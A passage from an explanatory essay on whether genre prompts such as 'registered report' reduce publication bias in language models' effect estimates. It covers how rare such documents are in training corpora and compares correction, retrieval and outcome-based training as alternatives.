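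Systematic reviews also far outnumber registered reports. *Nearly 80 systematic reviews were published each day* (Hoffmann, Allers and colleagues, 2021) estimated a rate for 2019 that comes to about 29,000 a year. The Cochrane Library has about 9,000. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (2025) found that systematic reviews grew 40.1-fold in number between 2000 and 2024 and meta-analyses 29.3-fold, while ordinary papers grew 2.6-fold. This growth doesn't necessarily make the prompting method work better, because most reviews don't correct their average for bias. Nobody appears to have counted those that do.

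Replication reports are harder to count because researchers use the word "replication" loosely. In the 12 psychology journals, 1,992 articles (3.4%) had a form of "replicate" in the title or abstract. That is an upper limit on the number of replication reports, since the search also finds articles in which researchers write that their own finding needs replication. Only 25 of the 1,992 also used a phrase such as "registered report".

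The last column of the table compares the counts with 80 million articles. The comparison is rough because the dates don't match exactly and a registry entry isn't an article.

| Documents | Number | Date of count | Per million articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered reports, completed | 483 | 2022 article | 6 |
| ClinicalTrials.gov entries | over 500,000 | 2026 article | over 6,000 |
| ClinicalTrials.gov entries with results | 61,330 | March 2024 | about 770 |
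| Public registrations on OSF | over 100,000 | 2026 article | over 1,250 |
| Cochrane reviews | about 9,000 | mid-2020s | about 110 |

### The share of a pretraining corpus

FineWeb, an open corpus that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, holds about 15 trillion tokens of web text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on a similar amount, and newer models probably train on more. The share of registered reports follows from the generous count and two assumptions, 10,000 words per report and four tokens for every three words:

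$$5{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 50 \text{ million words} \approx 67 \text{ million tokens},$$

$$\frac{67 \text{ million}}{15 \text{ trillion}} \approx 0.0000044, \text{ or one token in } 225{,}000.$$

With the 483 reports that Chambers and Tzavella counted, the share is one token in 2.3 million. Both shares would still be tiny if reports were twice as long as assumed.

A few thousand examples are probably enough for a model to learn the format, because registered reports share the same headings and much of the same wording. The model might also learn that null results are common in them. It can't learn much about a particular question this way, since most questions have one registered report or none. The exceptions, such as the 23-laboratory study of ego depletion, are well known because hundreds of other documents cite them.

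A model may also have learned about registered reports from articles that promote the format, which often contrast its 44% success rate with the 96% of ordinary articles. It could reproduce that contrast without having trained on any registered reports, and it would then apply the same shift to every topic.

### What open corpora contain

The Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, has 22 parts. Full articles from PubMed Central, the free archive of the US National Library of Medicine, make up about 11% of it, and abstracts from PubMed about 2%. None of the parts is a trial registry or a collection of Cochrane reviews, but PubMed includes the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, and the Pile's general web text may include other pages from Cochrane or trial registries. Only a few hundred registered reports existed by 2020, so the Pile can't contain more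 than that.

Most later corpora consist largely of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. A kind of document can be missing from these corpora for several reasons.

Paywalls are the most obvious obstacle to collecting this text, because a crawler without a subscription usually gets only the abstract. The abstract of a registered report gives the main result but not the approved plan, which a long genre prompt would imitate. Open-access journals are easier to collect. Two of them, *PLOS One* and *Frontiers in Psychology*, published 68 of the 82 labelled articles in the psychology search.

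Licences are a separate obstacle, because text that is free to read is not always licensed for reuse. Cochrane makes most of its newer reviews free to read after a year, but a developer who accepts only openly licensed text would still have to leave out many of them. PubMed Central likewise lets users download only part of its collection in bulk.

Common Crawl can miss registry records altogether because it saves pages without running their scripts. The current ClinicalTrials.gov site sends the browser a nearly empty page, which a script then fills from a database, and OSF works in much the same way. A developer can download the whole registry as data, but has to do so deliberately.

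Cleaning may remove even a captured record. For C4, an earlier web corpus from Google, developers kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. This rule would delete a row in a results table, such as "Deaths from any cause, 4, 7", but keep the paragraph describing the trial. The FDA's older drug reviews contain the missing antidepressant trials, but many are scanned images that need text recognition.

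We know much less about closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their training data only in broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed material, and don't list the documents. Outsiders can't tell whether a model's training text included the registry download, how often developers repeated scientific text, or which journals they licensed. Some academic publishers, including Wiley and Taylor & Francis, have sold AI companies access to their content. Such a deal adds some registered reports but far more ordinary articles, so it could make registered reports a smaller share of the training text.

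A user can test whether a little-known registered report was in the training data by giving the model its opening and checking whether the model continues it word for word. A match shows that the text was included, but the lack of one shows little, because models don't memorize most of what they train on.

### Fields, countries and years

Most registered reports are about psychology. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* found that 278 journals had adopted the format by July 2023. The share of journals offering it ranged from 0 to 7% across major research fields and from 0 to 34% across subfields, with experimental psychology highest. *What has Royal Society Open Science achieved in its first few years?* reports that most of the more than 170 registered report submissions to that journal, which takes work from all sciences, were in psychology.

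Coverage is uneven within psychology too. *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports* (Syed and Frankenhuis, 2025) describes slow uptake among researchers who study how mental disorders develop in childhood and adolescence. *Nature* began accepting registered reports in the natural sciences only in June 2026 (*Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, 2026). Researchers need time to run a study after its plan is accepted, so few completed reports from that change can be in any current model's training data.

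Medical trial registries cover some countries and periods better than others. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000 with 1,255 studies and that its mix of countries has changed considerably since. New laws and journal rules also make it hard to tell how much of the registry's growth reflects more research rather than more registration. The US requires results to be posted only for trials with an American link, so a drug tested mainly in Japan or China may have an entry without a results table, or an entry only in a national registry.

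The main trials of older treatments, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, took place decades before any registry existed. A model given a registry-style prompt about lithium would therefore draw on small, late trials or on what journals reported. Registered reports are newer still, so they don't fill this gap. They are also unlikely to cover neglected countries much better than ordinary articles do, since O’Mahony found few demographic differences between the authors of the two types.

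### Questions that have no such documents

Some subjects have almost no text in any of the five genres. Researchers can't randomly assign constitutions or central-bank policies to countries, or replicate a financial crisis. There is also almost no such text on catastrophes that have happened rarely or never, such as a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced AI.

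A model asked for a registered report on a subject that has none will still write one. For example, given the prompt "Registered Report, Stage 2: The effect of a nuclear war on world grain harvests", it combines what it learned about the genre with what it learned about the subject. The headings, power analysis and cautious tone come from psychology, while the figure for lost harvests comes from climate simulations and news stories about them. The label does not remove publication bias from that figure, because nobody submitted those simulations to a journal as registered reports. The continuation may also describe data collection that never took place.

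Reporting null results can make estimates of rare events worse. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and an honest trial gives it to 1,000 people. The probability that no one in the trial has liver failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The usual report will therefore say that no patient had liver failure, and so will the most likely continuation of a similar report. These reports are accurate, and averaging enough of them would give the right rate, but zero cases among 1,000 patients rules out only risks above about 0.3%, 30 times the true risk.

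For events that have never happened, there is no larger set of trials to average. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the risk were constant, that record would rule out only annual risks above about 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level. A report that "found no evidence" of a risk would be compatible with a 3% chance every year, or a better than even chance over 25 years. On such questions, prompting a model to write in a sober genre is likely to make its estimates too low, and no replication will correct them.

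### One label for different documents

Labels such as "registered report" also cover documents that were screened in different ways. Chambers and Tzavella list several variants of the format, including results-blind review, in which reviewers judge the plan without seeing the results, though the researchers already know them. This keeps journals from rejecting studies because of null results but does not stop p-hacking. At least 13 journals had adopted it.

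The largest source of confusion is probably JMIR Publications, which publishes the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* and related titles on digital health. JMIR's *What is a Registered Report* defines the format in the usual two stages and promises in-principle acceptance of the results paper. But the category depends on a published protocol, which should appear "ideally before data collection", according to JMIR's *Registered Report* page. JMIR tags protocols "DE", for "data existing", if enrolment had already begun.

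Anthony, Tisseaux and Naudet (2022), in *Published registered reports are rare, limited to one journal group*, examined all 93 randomized clinical trials they could find that were labeled as registered reports. All but one came from JMIR's journals. The protocol appeared after the first patient had joined in 79 trials, and clearly appeared before in only eight. None of the articles gave the date of in-principle acceptance. In 40, the main outcome differed from the one in the protocol. Of these, 27 reported a trial's primary analysis, and none mentioned the change.

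Reviewers can't improve a trial that has already started, and researchers who have seen some data can adjust the plan to fit them. The results were also more favourable than in psychology's registered reports. Anthony and colleagues classed 49 of the 93 as positive, 10 as mixed and 34 as negative, so 63% were at least partly positive. The looser rules need not explain the difference, because digital health trials may test better ideas than psychology studies do.

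JMIR Publications' *Registered Report* category has grown from 672 articles in a 2025 listing to 967 in early November 2026. Many of these articles are not experiments. Judging by their titles, only five of the 20 newest report the main results of a randomized trial. The others include interview studies, a survey and secondary analyses of earlier trials.

JMIR's journals are open access, so their articles are easier to collect than registered reports behind a paywall. If these articles supplied a third of the text a model associates with the label "registered report", and 63% of their results were positive against 44% elsewhere, the model would predict a positive result about 50% of the time. A user can make the stricter meaning of the label more likely by giving a date of in-principle acceptance in the prompt and a later date for the first participant, since none of the 93 trials reported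 a date of in-principle acceptance.

### The five kinds of document compared

The last column of the table gives the error to expect if a model imitates each genre perfectly.

| Genre | Filter removed | Filter remaining | Size | Fields covered | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered report | Rejection or shelving of null results; most p-hacking | Choice of proposals; loose use of the label | 483 in the 2022 count, perhaps a few thousand now | Mostly psychology and neuroscience | Too low for well-supported claims |
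| Trial registry | Need for a journal article; favourable wording | Unposted results; late registration; edited outcomes | About 61,000 entries with results | Drugs and devices, mainly trials with a US link | Benefits somewhat too high; mild side effects too few |
| Bias-corrected meta-analysis | Missing and inflated studies, by estimation | Assumptions of the statistical model; flaws in the studies | Unknown, a small part of about 29,000 systematic reviews a year | Mostly medicine and psychology | Either direction |
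| Replication study | Chance inflation of the original result | Choice of doubted claims; shortened treatments | At most 3.4% of articles in 12 psychology journals | Psychology, economics and other social sciences | Too low |
| Critical commentary | Favourable interpretation by authors | Critics' silence about sound papers | No count | Mostly disputed findings in medicine and psychology | Too low |

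## Correcting, retrieving and training as alternatives

On most subjects, a model's training data contains too few documents of these genres for the model to imitate them well. Besides naming a genre, users can get a less biased estimate by correcting the model's answer afterwards or giving it less filtered documents, and developers can train it on the results of experiments.

### Correcting the answer

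A correction starts with questions whose answers are already known. The user collects the model's forecast for each, fits a line that relates the results to the forecasts, and applies the line to new forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts effects of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 for four trials, which then find 0.08, 0.06, 0.18 and 0.18. The simplest line multiplies every forecast f by one factor β to approximate the result r. The factor with the smallest squared error is

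$$\beta = \frac{\sum f r}{\sum f^2} = \frac{0.146}{0.30} \approx 0.49,$$

so the user should roughly halve the model's forecasts. A forecast of 0.36 for a fifth trial becomes about 0.18.

Four trials are too few to estimate the correction factor reliably. The factor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.69, which puts the corrected forecast between 0.10 and 0.25. Forty trials with the same scatter would narrow the factor's interval to 0.45–0.53.

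The known results also have to come from studies that escaped selective publication. In the first section's example, the average published effect of a drug is 0.50 when the true effect is 0.20. If the model also predicts 0.50 and the user checks it against the journals, the correction factor is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.50. The user therefore needs results from registered reports, replications or complete sets of trials, the same documents that a genre prompt imitates. But a few dozen results may be enough, and the model need not have trained on any of them. Hullman and colleagues found that few of the papers they reviewed on simulated participants discussed whether the human results used as a benchmark might be noisy or biased.

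A correction factor fits only the model and the field it came from. GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments needed halving, while the slopes that Vivalt found for newer models imply a cut of only 10% to 14%. In machine learning, forecasts can be too small. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five leading models predict how much an idea would change the score on eight small tasks. All five underestimated the large changes, so halving those forecasts would make them worse.

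Researchers who can collect some data on the question itself can use a stricter method. Suppose 100 people rate a policy at 3.2 on average, and a model's predictions for the same people average 3.8, which is 0.6 too high. If its predictions for 10,000 other people from the same population average 3.7, the corrected estimate is 3.7 − 0.6, or 3.1. The model's predictions don't have to be accurate, because researchers can estimate their average error from the 100 real answers.

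The gains from this method have been small so far. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues cite, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combined estimate was at best as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

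Hullman and colleagues warn that every such correction needs enough human data to estimate the model's error. No method guarantees an unbiased estimate from a single finite sample, and a complicated description of the error can fit chance patterns in a few human answers. Once researchers have enough data to estimate the error well, those data may answer the question without the model. The correction will also be too weak if the model memorized the answers to the known questions.

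*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a rule for when to give up on simulated participants. Let b be the model's remaining bias and Δ the smallest effect of interest. If simulated answers vary as much as human ones and there is no other error, a study needs 1/(1 − |b|/Δ)² times as many simulated participants as human ones. That is four times as many when the bias is half the effect and a hundred times as many when it is nine-tenths. When the bias is as large as the effect, no number is enough and the researcher should stop.

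### Supplying the documents

When a user pastes a real registered report into the prompt, the model can base its answer on the report's contents, so it doesn't need to have learned the result in training or to recognize the genre from a heading. If the prompt contains only the heading "Registered Report, Stage 2", the model predicts what such a report would contain.

Suppose journals have published one trial of a drug, with an effect size of 0.35, and the registry holds two equally large unpublished trials that found 0.05 and 0.11. A model given all three results can average them to get 0.17, while a model given only a registry heading can at best lower 0.35 by a typical amount. The model will probably use the numbers it receives, since the models in Windisch's experiment nearly always followed an altered result in the prompt over the one they might have remembered.

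Retrieval works best when the documents address the question itself. If none do, the user has to rely on similar studies, and the composition effect returns because the model must judge how far they apply. In CT Open, registry results from similar trials improved the commercial models by a point or less on the most common type of question.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a document that a model receives with one that it writes itself. Its 405 questions are about the outcomes of physics, chemistry and biology experiments in papers published after March 2025. Models answered 14% to 26% of them correctly, and human experts about 20%. Background knowledge that experts had selected, mainly from earlier studies, raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background knowledge, their accuracy often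 fell, and in most cases adding the experts' selection didn't recover the lost accuracy.

A genre prompt resembles the self-written condition because the model writes the introduction, methods and result without outside information. But the comparison is indirect, since the experts chose their background for relevance, not for being less filtered, and the test measured correct answers rather than inflated effects. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, more context improved only the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5.

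Lee has proposed testing whether models forecast clinical trials better from unfiltered records than from filtered ones. The models would read records of related successes, related failures, both, or neither. In a fifth condition, they would read both along with an analysis of why each failure occurred. Lee expects forecasts to be worse with successes alone than with no records. That result would be the clearest sign so far that a filtered context causes bias, but nobody appears to have run the experiment.

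### Training on outcomes

Pretraining rewards a model for repeating the literature, including its inflated estimates. Developers can instead reward it for accurate forecasts, using many questions with known outcomes and a scoring rule that gives honest probabilities the best expected score.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the hypothesis is true and 0.49 if it is false. If hypotheses of this kind are true with probability q, the expected score is

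$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q. With q = 0.7, a forecaster who says 70% expects a score of 0.21, and one who exaggerates to 90% expects a worse score of 0.25. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if the expected score is best only when the forecaster states the true probability.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used proper scoring rules to train models on biology. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains about 96,000 hypotheses on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments, then gives the probability that a hidden experimental result supports the hypothesis. Half the hypotheses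 are true by design, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3, an open model, trained on 32,000 hypotheses from each field. One states a probability in words, and another, the classifier, outputs a number directly. The table also gives the AUC for ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | AUC |
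|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.82 |

The frontier models ranked hypotheses fairly well but did no better than a constant 50% on the Brier score, because their probabilities were too low. Publication bias would be expected to make them too high. The low probabilities may partly reflect the design, since Igoe and colleagues balanced source data that were originally unbalanced, and a low probability could have been a sensible guess about an ordinary hypothesis of this kind.

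Telling the models to start from a prior of 50% slightly improved their calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) but made their rankings worse. A genre label, like the warning about optimism in OptimismBench, is a vaguer hint of the same kind, because much of what it conveys is how often to expect success.

Igoe and colleagues tested correction alone by fitting a two-number adjustment to each model's probabilities on half the hypotheses in a field and applying it to the other half. This lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.277 to 0.200, nearly three-quarters of the way to the rescaled classifier's. The adjustment barely changed the rankings, because it applies the same curve to every probability. Rescaling therefore doesn't help a model distinguish inflated claims from sound ones, but training does.

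Training helped mainly in the fields it covered. When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, its Brier score was 0.254 for drug effects, 0.234 for gene dependencies and 0.299 for genetic variants. It clearly beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, only for gene dependencies. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. Even the calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in every field.

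EDB-Bio also points to a risk in supplying documents. When the models read the evidence one result at a time, all of them changed their probabilities by more than the outcomes justified. The untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning, changed its probabilities by about eight times too much, though random variation in its answers accounts for some of this. A model that reads three registry records may therefore give too much weight to a striking one. Averaging the effects in code avoids this.

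In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies absent from training, their best model's predictions matched people's responses 36% better. However, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that models fitted to behavioural data can fail badly under new experimental conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship, and that standard validation on held-out data doesn't reveal these failures.

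Training on failures requires records that scientists seldom publish, as *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* notes about chemistry. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested the value of such records in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*. They started with a model trained on nearly 400,000 patented reactions to predict a reaction's product, then gave it 22 more successful reactions and 748 failed ones. They also trained a second, simpler model to tell successes from failures, and used its output as the reward in reinforcement learning.

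The resulting accuracy was 58.6%, against 54.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, which had brought no improvement. With 220 successes, ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate, at 68.5% against 63.2%. Failures helped when successes were scarce, but adding 200 successes helped more. Toniato and colleagues created the failures in this test artificially, by moving one atom in the product to the wrong position. On a set of real laboratory results with few successes, the gain was similar, at 64.4% against 61.0%.

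These accuracy figures cover only reactions that worked. They show that training on failures can help a model predict which product forms, but not that it makes the model less likely to predict success for a reaction that would fail. *Scaling Science* (2026) cites a more practical result from materials synthesis, where a model trained on records that included failures recommended conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts chose. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failures, because it doesn't include the same model trained without them.

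*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) compared prompting, retrieval and training on a single task, though that task was judging research ideas, not estimating effects. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. Retrieved text and prompts that cast the judge as a scientist brought marginal gains, while a small model trained on the ratings beat leading models by up to 27%. That model was trained to match expert opinion, which can share the literature's biases.

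### When to use a genre prompt

If documents on the question exist, a user should supply them. If the field has a few dozen unfiltered results, correcting the model's estimates takes little work, and the correction's accuracy is easy to check. Training is worthwhile for a developer with thousands of outcomes. A genre prompt is most useful when none of this is possible, for instance in a new field without known outcomes, where a model trained on other fields would probably rank claims no better than it did before the training. It may also help when the model has learned from documents the user can't open, such as articles a publisher licensed to an AI company.

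Genre prompts can also quickly show how much an estimate depends on wording. A user can sample 50 continuations under a journal heading, 50 under a registered-report heading and 50 under an invented one. If the averages are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.49, the headings make little difference, but this doesn't show whether 0.50 is inflated. If only the registered-report heading gives 0.20, the model associates different numbers with different sources, so the user has good reason to look for the real documents before using either figure.

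How authentic the continuations look is a poor basis for choosing among headings. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a test of 11 interventions on climate attitudes. Models predicted individual answers nearly as closely as ordinary regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, but models with similar errors differed widely in how accurately they estimated the interventions' effects. Choosing the prompts that gave the most realistic individual answers made the estimated effects less accurate.
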